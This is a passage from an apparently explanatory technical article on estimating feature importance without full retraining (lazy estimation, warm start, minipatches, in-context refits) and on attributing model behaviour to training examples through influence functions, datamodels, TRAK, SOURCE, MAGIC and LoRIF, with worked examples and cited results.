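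4. Predict the errors from the gradients with a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients are the changes to make to the weights.
5. Add the changes to θ, run the updated network on test rows with feature *j* still at its average, and subtract the full model's loss.

In symbols, the change in the weights is the ω that minimises

Σᵢ [*Y*ᵢ − *f*(*X*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) − ω · ∇*f*(*X*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)]² + λ‖ω‖²,

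where *X*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is row *i* with feature *j* at its average, ∇*f* is the gradient from step 3, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the earlier example, *Y* = *X*₁ + noise and *X*₁ and *X*₂ have a correlation of 0.9, so the full model has a weight of 1 on *X*₁ and 0 on *X*₂. Once *X*₁ is fixed at 0, the model predicts 0 and its error is *Y*. In a linear model the gradients are the inputs, so step 4 regresses *Y* on *X*₂ and finds a coefficient of 0.9. The updated model predicts 0.9*X*₂, exactly as a retrained model would, and the score is 0.19.

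The penalty pulls the score back towards the one that mean replacement gives. With 1,000 rows and λ = √1,000, the score is 0.191, but with an extremely large λ the weights do not change and the score is 1. Gao and colleagues require λ to grow as √*n*. Their paper writes the first term as an average over rows, but their proof uses the sum, as the formula above does. With an average, a penalty of that size would shrink the adjustment to the weights towards zero as the number of rows grew.

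For a neural network, the adjustment is accurate only if the output is close to linear in the weights over the distance the weights must move. Very wide networks usually meet this condition because each weight needs to move only a little. The theory also assumes that some combination of the gradients can reproduce the missing adjustment. The adjustment must start from the full model's weights. When Gao and colleagues started from random weights, the estimates were much less accurate and varied more. Widening the network improved the coverage of their confidence intervals but took more time.

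Under these assumptions, they prove that the error of the score shrinks as 1/√*n*. They tested this on the simulation with two useful features, weighted 2.5 and 3.5, to which they added two useless ones. Over 100 data sets of 1,000 rows, both lazy estimation and retraining had little bias, and their 95% intervals covered the true values about as often as they should. Lazy estimation took 0.6 seconds on average, including the time to choose the penalty, and retraining took 7.5 seconds. In another simulation, the intervals for useless features had poor coverage, as LOCO theory predicts for features with zero importance.

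Their climate example tests lazy estimation on strongly correlated features. They used 40 climate-model simulations of the years 1940 to 2005 to predict winter precipitation in the southwestern United States from ten ocean indices. Each index is the average summer surface temperature of one ocean region, relative to its usual value. Some of the regions used to track El Niño overlap, so their indices are nearly interchangeable. Mean replacement gave two of these indices, Niño 3 and Niño 3.4, far more importance than retraining did, while lazy estimation came close to the retrained values.

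Gao and colleagues connect the Niño indices' low LOCO scores with research suggesting that forecasters overstate El Niño's predictive value. The scores are weak support for that, because overlapping indices would score low even if El Niño determined the rainfall. Removing all the Niño indices together would be a better test.

They also predicted the same precipitation from 220 separate points in the Pacific, removing between 10% and 99% of the points as in ROAR. The error from lazy estimation stayed close to the error after retraining, whereas mean replacement greatly overstated the increase in error even when few points were missing. The time saved was smaller here, at 1.8 seconds against 3.2.

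### Lazy estimation for yes-or-no outcomes

*Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (Singh, Pennella and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to binary outcomes by replacing squared error with cross-entropy. Step 4 becomes a logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which has no direct solution. The computer therefore solves a series of weighted ridge regressions, each starting from the previous answer, until the weights converge.

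The usual confidence interval requires the reduced model's error to shrink faster than 1/*n*^¼, but the original proof shows only that it shrinks at that rate. Singh and colleagues also prove that it shrinks faster, provided that the penalty lies in a suitable range, the gradients are sufficiently concentrated in a few directions, and the number of weights grows more slowly than √*n*/log *n*.

The last condition is hard to reconcile with real networks. With 5,000 rows, as in the paper's simulations, √*n*/log *n* is about 8, but the network in those simulations had ten inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units, or about 3,000 weights. No single network violates the condition, because it restricts only how fast networks may grow with the number of rows, but the theorem offers little reassurance about a network of this size. The condition also conflicts with the usual reason for trusting the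 linear approximation, which is that the network has far more weights than it needs.

A second difficulty is with the test they build on this result, which divides a feature's score by its standard error and compares the ratio with a normal distribution to decide whether the feature is useless. The variance in their formula is zero for a useless feature, so the test still needs one of the remedies for zero importance described earlier.

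### Warm start with early stopping

Lazy estimation becomes expensive for large networks. For a network with a million weights and 5,000 training rows, the gradients in step 3 amount to 5 billion numbers, or about 20 gigabytes, and they have to be computed again for every feature. Sun and Raskutti (2024), in *Reliable and Scalable Variable Importance Estimation via Warm-Start and Early Stopping*, avoid the regression and simply continue training:

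1. Train the full model.
2. Set feature *j* to its average in all the training rows, and set a quarter of those rows aside for validation.
3. Continue training on the remaining rows, starting from the full model's weights (the warm start).
4. After each pass through the data, measure the loss on the validation rows. Stop when it has not improved for a chosen number of passes.
5. Compare the losses of the two models on separate test rows.

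In the example with *X*₁ and *X*₂, the weight on *X*₂ starts at 0, and each training step moves it part of the remaining way to 0.9. With a step size of 0.1, the score falls from 1 before the first step to 0.29 after ten steps, 0.20 after 20 and 0.19 after 50. Stopping too soon therefore makes a feature look more important than it is. Training for too long can also raise the score, because the reduced model starts to fit noise. Early stopping acts much like the ridge penalty in lazy estimation, and fewer steps correspond to a stronger penalty.

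The method also works for boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The analyst keeps the existing trees, sets the feature to its average, and adds new trees to correct the resulting errors.

Sun and Raskutti prove that the reduced model's squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n* for wide networks and for one kind of boosted tree. The guarantee for trees is of limited use because it requires adding so much noise to the choice of splits that the trees are built almost at random, and analysts don't build them that way.

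Their simulations are more encouraging. With 5,000 rows and a linear outcome, the warm-start score stayed close to the true value as the correlation between two features rose, while mean replacement increasingly overestimated it. The network's 95% intervals had close to the right coverage at correlations up to 0.8, but coverage dropped sharply at a correlation of 1, where the true importance is zero. The intervals for boosted trees became unreliable at high correlations even below 1.

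In a comparison on 5,000 rows, warm start was about as precise as lazy estimation and took much less time. Lazy estimation was slow mainly because it repeated the regression many times to choose the penalty by cross-validation.

The table lists measured times for both shortcuts. The times come from different computers and programs, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Task | Retraining | Shortcut | Times faster |
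|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy: four features, 1,000 rows | 7.5 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 12.5 |
| Lazy: removing points from 220 ocean temperatures | 3.2 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 1.8 |
| Lazy: Shapley values, 100 features, 500 training rows | 273 seconds | 50 seconds | 5.4 |
| Warm start: Shapley values, ten features, 5,000 rows, network | 5.44 hours | 2.98 hours | 1.8 |
| Warm start: the same with boosted trees | 154 seconds | 57 seconds | 2.7 |

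These savings are useful but modest, because both methods still produce one reduced model per feature or subset, so the total computing time still grows with the number of features. If each of 2,525 runs took half as long, the total time would still equal that of more than 1,200 runs at the original speed. Sun and Raskutti attribute the long times for their network largely to unoptimised code, and better code might change the ratio in either direction.

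They also applied warm start to 7,384 hourly records from a gas turbine in Turkey, predicting nitrogen oxide emissions from nine sensor measurements. The LOCO scores were all small because the measurements carry overlapping information. Turbine inlet temperature had the highest Shapley value, while air humidity and pressure added little. For both kinds of score, warm start gave values close to those from retraining, while mean replacement often gave higher ones.

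A warm-started model can differ from the one that fresh training would produce. In a linear regression, long enough training leads to the same predictions from any starting point. But a neural network has many good solutions, and a few more training steps usually lead to one near the full model. This may reduce seed noise, since the two models share an initialisation. However, if fresh training would have produced a model that predicts better without the feature, the warm-started importance score is too high.

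### Minipatch ensembles

Gan, Zheng and Allen's minipatch approach trains no reduced models at all. A minipatch is a small random sample of both rows and columns. Little and colleagues, who extended the approach to interactions, describe how it works:

1. Draw a minipatch and train a small model on it. Repeat this many times.
2. To predict a row's outcome with all the features available, average the small models that did not train on that row.
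3. To predict it without feature *j*, average only those that trained on neither that row nor that column.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second, and average over all the rows.

After step 1, every score is a different average of the same models. Suppose each minipatch contains 10% of the rows and 10 of 100 columns. If training time is proportional to the size of the table, each small model takes 1% as long to train as a full one. Training 10,000 of them then takes as long as training 100 full models, which is about the same as a single round of LOCO without cross-fitting or repeated seeds. But the same small models also give scores for all 4,950 pairs of features, since about 81% of the models leave out both features in any given pair. Every row also serves as test data, so the analyst does not have to set any aside.

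The theory behind the confidence intervals requires many small minipatches. The number of rows in each must grow more slowly than the square root of the total number of rows, *n*. The number of minipatches must grow faster than *n* log *n*, which is about 92,000 for 10,000 rows. The predictions of different small models must also stay within a fixed distance of one another.

The main limitation is that the scores describe the ensemble, so this method cannot give the LOCO scores of a neural network trained on the whole table. The ensemble may also be a poor predictor. With 10 of 100 columns in each minipatch, nine out of ten small models are trained without a given feature, so the average gives that feature about a tenth of its proper weight. In a linear model with independent features, its score is then only about a fifth of the population LOCO score. The features can still rank in the right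 order, because their scores all shrink by a similar factor. The ensemble underweights interactions even more, since two given columns appear together in fewer than 1% of the minipatches. Larger minipatches reduce both problems but require more computation.

### Dropping a column from the context

A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on a large collection of tables. The user gives it labelled rows, called the context, and new cases to predict. It returns predictions without changing its weights. To "refit" it without a feature, the user deletes that column from both the context and the new cases and runs the model again. LOCO then takes *p* + 1 runs for *p* features, with no further training and no settings to tune.

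Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested in November 2026 whether such refits recover population importance. They generated data for 48 scenarios, one for each combination of 200 or 1,000 rows, 10 or 50 features, correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within certain pairs of features, and four kinds of outcome. In the linear outcome, the relevant features add up. In the threshold outcome, each relevant feature counts only when it is positive. The nonlinear outcome combines linear, squared, sine and absolute-value terms, and the interaction outcome consists only of products of two terms. In every scenario, 30% of the features affected the outcome and 60% were pure noise. The rest were proxies, which don't affect the outcome but can be correlated with a feature that does.

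They repeated each scenario 50 times and measured the losses on 2,000 fresh rows. They compared two foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted tree (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and an elastic net. The LOCO scores alone required 62,400 fits or refits of each model.

The researchers tested whether the features that affected the outcome got the highest LOCO scores. For each method, they selected as many top-scoring features as there were relevant ones and counted the share that were correct. For both the foundation models and the boosted trees, this share averaged about 0.94 to 0.99 for linear and threshold outcomes and 0.79 to 0.83 for pure interactions. The elastic net, which fits only linear functions, scored 0.365 on the interactions, compared with about 0.35 for random picks. In-context refits were therefore about as good as retrained trees at finding the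 relevant features.

The foundation models ranked the features more accurately than the trees did. For nonlinear outcomes, the correlation between the estimated and true LOCO rankings was about 0.81 to 0.82 for the foundation models and 0.74 to 0.78 for the trees. For interactions, it was 0.73 to 0.75 for the foundation models and 0.65 to 0.71 for the trees. The table shows how the comparison changed with the type of score.

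| Score | Outcome and measure | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature models | Nonlinear, share of features right | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.774 to 0.845 |
| LOCO | Interactions, error in relative sizes (lower is better) | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.044 to 0.058 |
| SAGE, conditional | Nonlinear, rank correlation | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.788 to 0.816 |

The foundation models had no clear advantage with SAGE, which does not refit any models. One exception to their advantage with LOCO was the setting with 1,000 rows, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and pure interactions, where the trees identified 75% of the features with a positive population score, compared with 67% for TabPFN-3 and 57% for TabICLv2.

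The foundation models' advantage in the other cases may come partly from reusing the tree models' full-model settings for every reduced model. A number of trees that suits 50 features can badly overfit when only one feature is left, which would especially hurt the tree models' single-feature scores. The foundation models had no such settings to reuse.

Refitting without training still took enough computation to limit the study. A foundation model has to process the whole context again whenever a column is removed, and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen describe the comparison as particularly computationally demanding for these models. They cut the TabPFN-3 ensemble from eight members to four and computed SAGE only for 10 features. With 200 rows and 50 features, they calculated LOCO for only 30 of the features. They did not measure running times, so their results support in-context refits for accuracy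 and convenience but do not show that these refits are faster than retraining boosted trees.

### Why repeating the fine-tuning is not enough

Deleting a column from the context removes everything the model could have learned from that column, provided that the table was not also in the model's original training data. In the simulation it could not have been, because the researchers generated new data. Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller data set for a particular task, which changes the model's weights. Repeating the fine-tuning without an input may take little computation, but it does not necessarily give a LOCO score, because the model could have learned from that input during pretraining.

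But both fine-tuned models start from the same pretrained weights, so comparing them can show only what the input contributed during fine-tuning. In the linear example, fine-tuning with *X*₁ fixed at 0 gave the model a weight of 0.9 on *X*₂ but left its weight on *X*₁ at 1, because an input that is always 0 produces no gradient for its own weight. That weight had no effect while *X*₁ remained 0, but the model would still respond to real values of *X*₁ as strongly as before.

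Pretraining can also help a model compensate for a missing input. BERT learned during pretraining to predict hidden words from the words around them. If an analyst deletes "great" from every film review and fine-tunes BERT again, the new classifier may infer from the rest of the sentence that a word of praise is missing. A network trained from scratch on the same reviews would have had far less training in this, so it would probably lose more accuracy.

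The smaller loss is the right figure for a developer who will start from BERT anyway and wants to know whether the task data need to include that word. It does not measure how much the classifier depends on everything BERT has learned about the word. Measuring that would require repeating the pretraining on text without the word, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning.

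## What if the thing left out is a training example?

An analyst can also delete a row instead of a column, retrain, and see how the model's behaviour changes. Researchers do this to find the mislabelled image behind a wrong prediction, or the passage of text from which a language model learned a claim. Let θ(*D*) stand for the model trained on the data set *D*, and let *f* measure the behaviour of interest, usually the loss on one test case, called the query. The leave-one-out effect of a training example *z* is

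*f*(θ(*D* without *z*)) − *f*(θ(*D*)).

If *f* is a loss, a positive effect means the example was helping. The subtraction is the same as in LOCO, but it can require far more training runs. LOCO on a table with 12 columns requires 12 reduced models, while leaving out each passage in turn from a text collection with 232,585 passages requires 232,585.

### A small change in one example's weight

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. It asks how the trained model would respond if one example counted slightly less, and extrapolates from there to removing it. In this section, "weight" means how much an example counts in training, and the numbers inside the model are its parameters, θ. The derivation has six steps:

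1. Training chooses the θ that minimises J(θ), the average loss over *N* examples. At the minimum the gradient is zero: ∇J(θ) = 0.
2. Subtract ε times the loss of example *z* from J. At ε = 0 the example counts fully, and at ε = 1/*N* it has no weight left.
3. Each ε has its own minimum θ(ε), where ∇J(θ(ε)) − ε∇L_z(θ(ε)) = 0.
4. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε at ε = 0. The result is H · dθ/dε = ∇L_z(θ), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
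5. Solve for dθ/dε and multiply by 1/*N*. The parameters change by about (1/*N*) H⁻¹∇L_z(θ).
6. Multiply by the gradient of *f* to get the change in behaviour:

leave-one-out effect ≈ (1/*N*) ∇*f*(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_z(θ).

The influence curve of an estimator comes from the same idea.

For example, suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number θ that predicts all of them. If the loss is half the squared error, the best θ is the mean, 4. Without the 10 the mean is 2, so removing it changes θ by −2. In the formula, the gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, the Hessian is 1 and *N* is 4, so the estimated change is −1.5. The estimate is too small because the formula uses the curvature of all four losses, although removing the 10 also removes a quarter of that curvature. For a mean, the estimate is always (*N* − 1)/*N* of the true change, so with 1,000 numbers the error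 is 0.1%.

Step 6 adds a second approximation by assuming that the loss keeps changing at its initial rate. If the query's true value is 3, its loss is 0.5 both before and after the removal, because 4 and 2 are equally far from 3. But the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 1.5, which would make it negative.

The Hessian is the hard part for a large model. GPT2-small has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 15 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang, who brought influence functions into machine learning in 2017, avoided storing it by solving for H⁻¹∇*f* step by step. With that vector for a query, scoring a training example takes one gradient and one dot product.

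### Why the formula fails in neural networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Both assumptions are usually false for neural networks.

If a network has more parameters than training examples, many parameter settings can fit the data equally well. For example, if a model predicts *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*B* from the two identical columns, raising *w*₁ and lowering *w*₂ by the same amount leaves its predictions unchanged. The loss is therefore flat in that direction, and the Hessian has no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal so that it can be inverted. Damping also changes the estimate. In the example with four numbers, a λ of 0.5 changes it from −1.5 to −1.

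Developers also stop training before it reaches a minimum, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. Suppose θ starts at 0 and takes ten gradient steps of size 0.1. It ends at 2.61, short of the minimum at 4. Ten steps without the number 10 end at 1.30, so the true effect of removing it is −1.30, but the formula applied at 2.61 gives −1.85.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the difference between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. The first three are differences in the question:

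- **Starting point:** Retraining usually starts from random parameters, while the formula describes small movements from the trained ones.
- **Damping:** It penalises any movement away from the trained parameters.
- **Unfinished training:** If retraining continues from a model that had not converged, much of the change comes from the extra training and not from the missing example.

The other two parts are calculation errors. One comes from treating the response as linear, and the other from solving for H⁻¹∇*f* only approximately. The first three parts were larger in every neural network that Bae and colleagues tested.

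They conclude that influence functions estimate something other than the leave-one-out effect, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the θ that minimises

(1/*N*) Σᵢ D(*ŷ*ᵢ(θ), *ŷ*ᵢ(θₛ)) − (1/*N*) L_z(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²,

where θₛ is the trained model, *ŷ*ᵢ is a model's prediction for example *i*, and D is a measure of distance between predictions (a Bregman divergence). For squared error, D is the squared difference. The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to what they were, the second makes the model worse on example *z*, and the third keeps the parameters close to their trained values. The PBRF therefore describes how this particular model would change if it had to unlearn one example and keep everything else as it was.

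To test this, they chose 20 training examples at random and retrained networks with each one left out in turn. The table shows how well the influence estimates correlated with the changes in test loss on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from the original starting point | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
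| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, unrelated numbers can easily have a correlation of 0.4 in either direction, so the first two columns show little except that the agreement was poor. The correlations in the last column are far outside that range, although LeNet's rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52. For logistic regression with a penalty, where the formula's assumptions hold, the estimates did match retraining.

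Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF should replace retraining as the standard for judging influence estimates, because tasks such as finding mislabelled examples do not need exact retraining. Some researchers have adopted this standard. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), for example, compares its estimates of the influence of groups of examples with the PBRF rather than with retraining. This is a good test of whether researchers have calculated the formula accurately. But it doesn't help a developer who wants to know what would happen if a document had never been in the training data, because estimates can correlate highly with the PBRF and not at all with retraining, as the table shows.

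### When the effect is smaller than the noise

The poor match with retraining may also be due to unreliable retraining results. The effect of one example shrinks roughly as 1/*N*, but seed noise doesn't shrink the same way.

Suppose that removing an example typically changes a query's loss by 0.001. Suppose also that, as in the earlier LOCO example, seed noise alone makes the difference in loss between two separately trained models vary by about 0.028. Even perfect predictions of the true effects would then have a correlation of only about 0.04 with effects measured from one pair of models per example. Averaging 50 pairs per example would raise this to 0.24, and reaching 0.9 would take about 3,400 pairs per example. Using the same seed for both models in a pair cancels some of the noise, but removing one example can still change how the rest of training proceeds.

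*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained model as one random draw from the models its training procedure could have produced. Removing an example changes the distribution of those draws, and an attribution method should predict that change, not the result of any single run. The paper describes leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". Noise is a fair defence of influence functions against low correlations measured with few seeds, but those correlations do not support influence functions either, so only more retraining can settle the question.

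Removing a training example can change the distribution of a model's predictions without changing their average much. In a small regression example, removing one data point moved the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour hardly moved the average but made predictions vary much more from seed to seed. The ordinary leave-one-out effect would miss the neighbour's influence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used influence functions to choose MNIST images whose removal should make a network's output more consistent across seeds, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

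They also offer a new justification for influence functions, which starts from a method called unrolled differentiation. Instead of assuming a minimum, this method follows a small change in an example's weight through every training step. For gradient descent on the whole data set with step size η, the sensitivity *r* of the parameters changes at each step according to

*r*ₜ₊₁ = *r*ₜ − ηH*r*ₜ + η∇L_z(θₜ),

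starting from zero. In the example with four numbers, dividing *r* by 4 after ten steps gives −1.36, close to the true effect of −1.30 and much better than the −1.85 from the influence formula. As training continues, the unrolled estimate approaches −1.5, which is the influence estimate at the minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the same convergence happens in networks with many minima, apart from movements along flat directions. The proof requires training to settle at a minimum with ever smaller steps. It therefore explains why influence functions can work without a single minimum, but does not cover models that developers stop early.

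### 2,550 training runs for 50 examples

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing one training example at a time, using enough seeds to make the comparison meaningful. They trained GPT2-small on 1,024 Wikipedia passages, so each passage had a much larger share of the total weight than it would in the full collection of 232,585.

Before computing any scores, the researchers picked 50 of the training passages at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each lacked a different one of those 50, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within a seed, all the models had the same initial parameters and saw the passages in the same order. The researchers deleted the missing passage from its batch without moving any other passage, so that batch had seven passages instead of eight. For each of 487 query passages, they averaged the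 change in loss over the 50 seeds.

They then compared these measured effects with influence estimates from two methods, LoGRA and LoRIF. LoGRA compresses each training example's gradient with random projections and stores the result. LoRIF, their own method, compresses the stored gradients further so that it can use a more detailed projection. They averaged each method's scores over the 50 full models.

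| Method | Average rank correlation with the measured effects | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |
| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |

Influence estimates therefore contain information about how removing a single passage from the training data affects a language model. With a rank correlation of 0.4, the estimates put about 64% of pairs of passages in the right order for a typical query, assuming roughly normal values. Guessing would get 50% right. The estimates are useful for finding passages to inspect, but not for deciding whether any one passage mattered.

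The true agreement may be higher, because averaging over 50 seeds still leaves some noise in the measured effects. Comparing the effects from 25 of the seeds with those from the other 25 would show how much noise remains. The intervals are also too narrow to apply to other passages, because they account for the choice of queries but not for the choice of the 50 removals, which all 487 queries share.

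Li and colleagues also removed groups of passages from the full collection, choosing them separately for each of ten queries. Removing the 128 passages that LoRIF ranked highest, about 0.06% of the collection, raised the query's perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts a text) by 0.87 on average. Removing the 128 ranked lowest reduced it by 0.07. LoGRA's choices had almost the same effects. Rankings that are unreliable for single passages can still identify a group that matters, because their errors partly cancel across many passages.

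### Retraining on random subsets

Single removals use retraining inefficiently, since each run provides information about only one example. Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, get information about every example from every run:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for example half of the examples each time.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its behaviour on the query.
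3. Fit a linear regression that predicts this behaviour from which examples were in the subset.
4. Use each example's coefficient as its score.

With 10,000 subsets of half the data, each example is present in about 5,000 runs and absent from the rest, so much of the noise averages out. According to *TRAK* (2023), methods of this kind attributed predictions more accurately than the less compute-intensive alternatives of the time, but required training thousands or tens of thousands of models.

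A datamodel's coefficient can differ from a leave-one-out effect. If two documents state the same fact and either one is enough for the model to learn it, each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. But when the datamodel is fitted to models trained on random halves of the data, the other document is missing about half the time, so each gets about half the credit. Shapley values split credit between columns *A* and *B* in a similar way.

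Random subsets also provide the most common test of methods that avoid retraining, the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, the analyst draws *M* random subsets *S*₁, …, *S*_M, retrains on each, and compares the results with what the attribution scores predict:

LDS = rank correlation of { E[*f*(θ(*S*ⱼ))] } with { Σ_{z in Sⱼ} τ(*z*) }, over *j* = 1, …, *M*.

Here τ(*z*) is the method's score for example *z*, signed so that a positive value means adding the example should raise *f*, and E is the average over seeds. The method itself scores 1 if it ranks the subsets in exactly the right order.

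The linear datamodeling score tests the order of the predictions but not their size. For example, the influence estimates for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 give their contributions to the mean as −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 1.5. Adding these up for each of the six possible pairs ranks the pairs in the same order as their true means, so the score is 1, even though the estimated effect of removing the 10 was 25% too small.

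The score also depends on how much data the analyst removes. Li and colleagues trained 500 models, five on each of 100 random halves of the data. Halving the data produces large differences that are easy to measure, but a method that predicts them well may not predict the effect of removing a single example as well. Scores from studies that removed different shares of the data are therefore not comparable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues add that the score measures only changes in the average over seeds, and they suggest versions that also compare the spread.

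### TRAK and SOURCE

TRAK reduces the computation that influence functions need by compressing the gradients. The analyst trains several models, computes each one's gradient for every training example and query, and uses a random projection to reduce each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers. The matrix that stands in for the Hessian is then small enough to invert. The analyst averages the scores over the models to reduce seed noise. Like lazy estimation, TRAK treats the model as linear in its parameters. *TRAK* reported that the method was as fast as earlier gradient methods and much better at predicting a model's behaviour.

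Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduced SOURCE, which approximates unrolled differentiation. Exact unrolling used to require storing the parameters at every step, and the largest model anyone had applied it to had about 300,000 parameters. SOURCE instead divides training into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient and Hessian stay the same within each. In a direction with curvature σ, a segment of *K* steps of size η multiplies the example's average gradient by

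(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ.

In directions where the curvature is high, this factor is close to 1/σ, as in the influence formula. In directions where it is low, the factor is close to η*K*, because training has not had time to move far. SOURCE then accounts for how much later segments of training undo the change.

In the example with ten training steps, σ is 1 and η*K* is 1, so the factor is 0.632. The average gradient for the number 10 over those steps is −8.61. Multiplying the two and dividing by 4 gives −1.36, which matches the result of exact unrolling to two decimal places.

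SOURCE treats segments of training separately, so it can estimate what an example contributed during pretraining even if fine-tuning followed. The influence formula cannot distinguish the two stages. In tests ranging from small regressions to a language model with 120 million parameters, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining without groups of examples better than earlier methods did, especially for models that had not converged or had been trained in several stages. With six saved checkpoints, SOURCE took about six times as much computation as influence functions using the same approximation to the Hessian.

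### MAGIC and the exact derivative

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative through training exactly for models far larger than 300,000 parameters. The method trains the model, then goes through the training steps in reverse. At each step, it reloads the model's earlier state and the batch of examples, and calculates how much each example's weight affected a query through that step. Adding up these contributions gives the exact influence of every training example on that one query.

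Ilyas and Engstrom also fix the seed, including the order of the data. They split the squared error of any prediction about a retrained model into two parts:

E[(*f̂* − *f*)²] = (*f̂* − E[*f*])² + Var(*f*),

where *f̂* is the prediction, *f* is the retrained model's actual behaviour, and E and Var are the average and variance over seeds. No attribution method can reduce the second part. With a fixed seed it is zero, and the question becomes how this particular training run would have ended without certain examples.

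For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96 when the researchers removed random 1% subsets of the training data, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It scored 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, while TRAK and EK-FAC (a more detailed approximation to the Hessian) did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, not just their order. Its accuracy fell when they removed more of the data, such as 20%, because a straight line fits less well further from the full data set.

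The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. TRAK averages over models to estimate what happens across seeds, but here it was tested on the outcome for one seed. MAGIC predicts the outcome for one seed almost perfectly, but the older methods may predict averages better than these scores suggest. An analyst could also estimate the average with MAGIC by repeating it for many seeds, which would take many times the computation.

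MAGIC's main drawback is that it handles one query at a time, and each takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long for a single query, but further queries add little, so they take less computation overall when there are many. Retraining can also take less computation than MAGIC. For the 1,024 passages and 487 queries in the GPT2-small experiment, MAGIC would need as much computation as roughly 1,500 to 2,400 training runs. Retraining without each passage in turn takes 1,025 runs per seed and measures the effect on every query directly.

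MAGIC also requires the training procedure to respond smoothly to small changes in the examples' weights, and many standard procedures do not. Starting the calculation after a few hundred training steps can work around this, but the result then leaves out the examples' influence during those steps.

### Large models and repeated facts

Compressed influence functions are still the usual choice in late 2026 for large language models with many queries. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), for example, left out MAGIC and SOURCE because neither scales well to many queries. The table shows Li and colleagues' measurements on the full collection of 232,585 passages, again with GPT2-small. The query time is the total for all 487 queries.

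| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Preparation | Time for queries | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 7 hours | 20 hours | 2 GiB |
| LoRIF, detailed | 0.343 | 6 hours | 287 seconds | 511 GiB |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 37 minutes | 211 seconds | 575 GiB |
| LoRIF, compact | 0.139 | 18 minutes | 3 seconds | 4 GiB |

The Hessian is essential to these scores. A method that simply multiplied the compressed gradients together, without correcting for curvature, scored 0.058.

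Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to Apertus-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The more detailed version took 200 hours to prepare and could then score 1,000 queries in 14 minutes. Retraining a model this large many times was not feasible, so they trained it for one more step on the highest-ranked examples and checked whether the queried answer became more likely. Its probability rose by 0.39 percentage points with LoRIF's choices and 0.18 with LoGRA's. On GPT2-small, this test ranked the gradient methods in much the same order as the linear datamodeling score. But it measures the effect of training on an example again, which could be large even if leaving the example out would have changed nothing.

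Attribution is harder when many training documents contain the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents each fact came from. They varied the number of documents per fact and measured what share of the right documents each method ranked at the top. TRAK found about 90% with one document per fact but less than 10% with 50, and EK-FAC dropped from 70% to 45%. The other gradient methods, including SOURCE, never found more than 35%, while an ordinary keyword search did well throughout.

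Part of the problem was the loss. The gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct word. If the model has learned a fact so well that *p* is 0.99, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be without this factor, and the words that state the fact hardly count. Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and scored each document by its highest-scoring words instead of averaging over all words. Together, the two changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate benchmark that did use retraining, changing the loss alone improved the results of TRAK, EK-FAC and a simple gradient method by a factor of up to 4.9.

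However, finding the documents that state a fact and estimating leave-one-out effects are different tasks. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them should change the model very little, so a perfect estimator of that effect would score all 50 near zero. Some of the drop in TRAK's and EK-FAC's results may therefore reflect accurate estimates. Showing that the model depends on these documents requires removing all 50 together.

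## What has retraining language models without chosen text shown?

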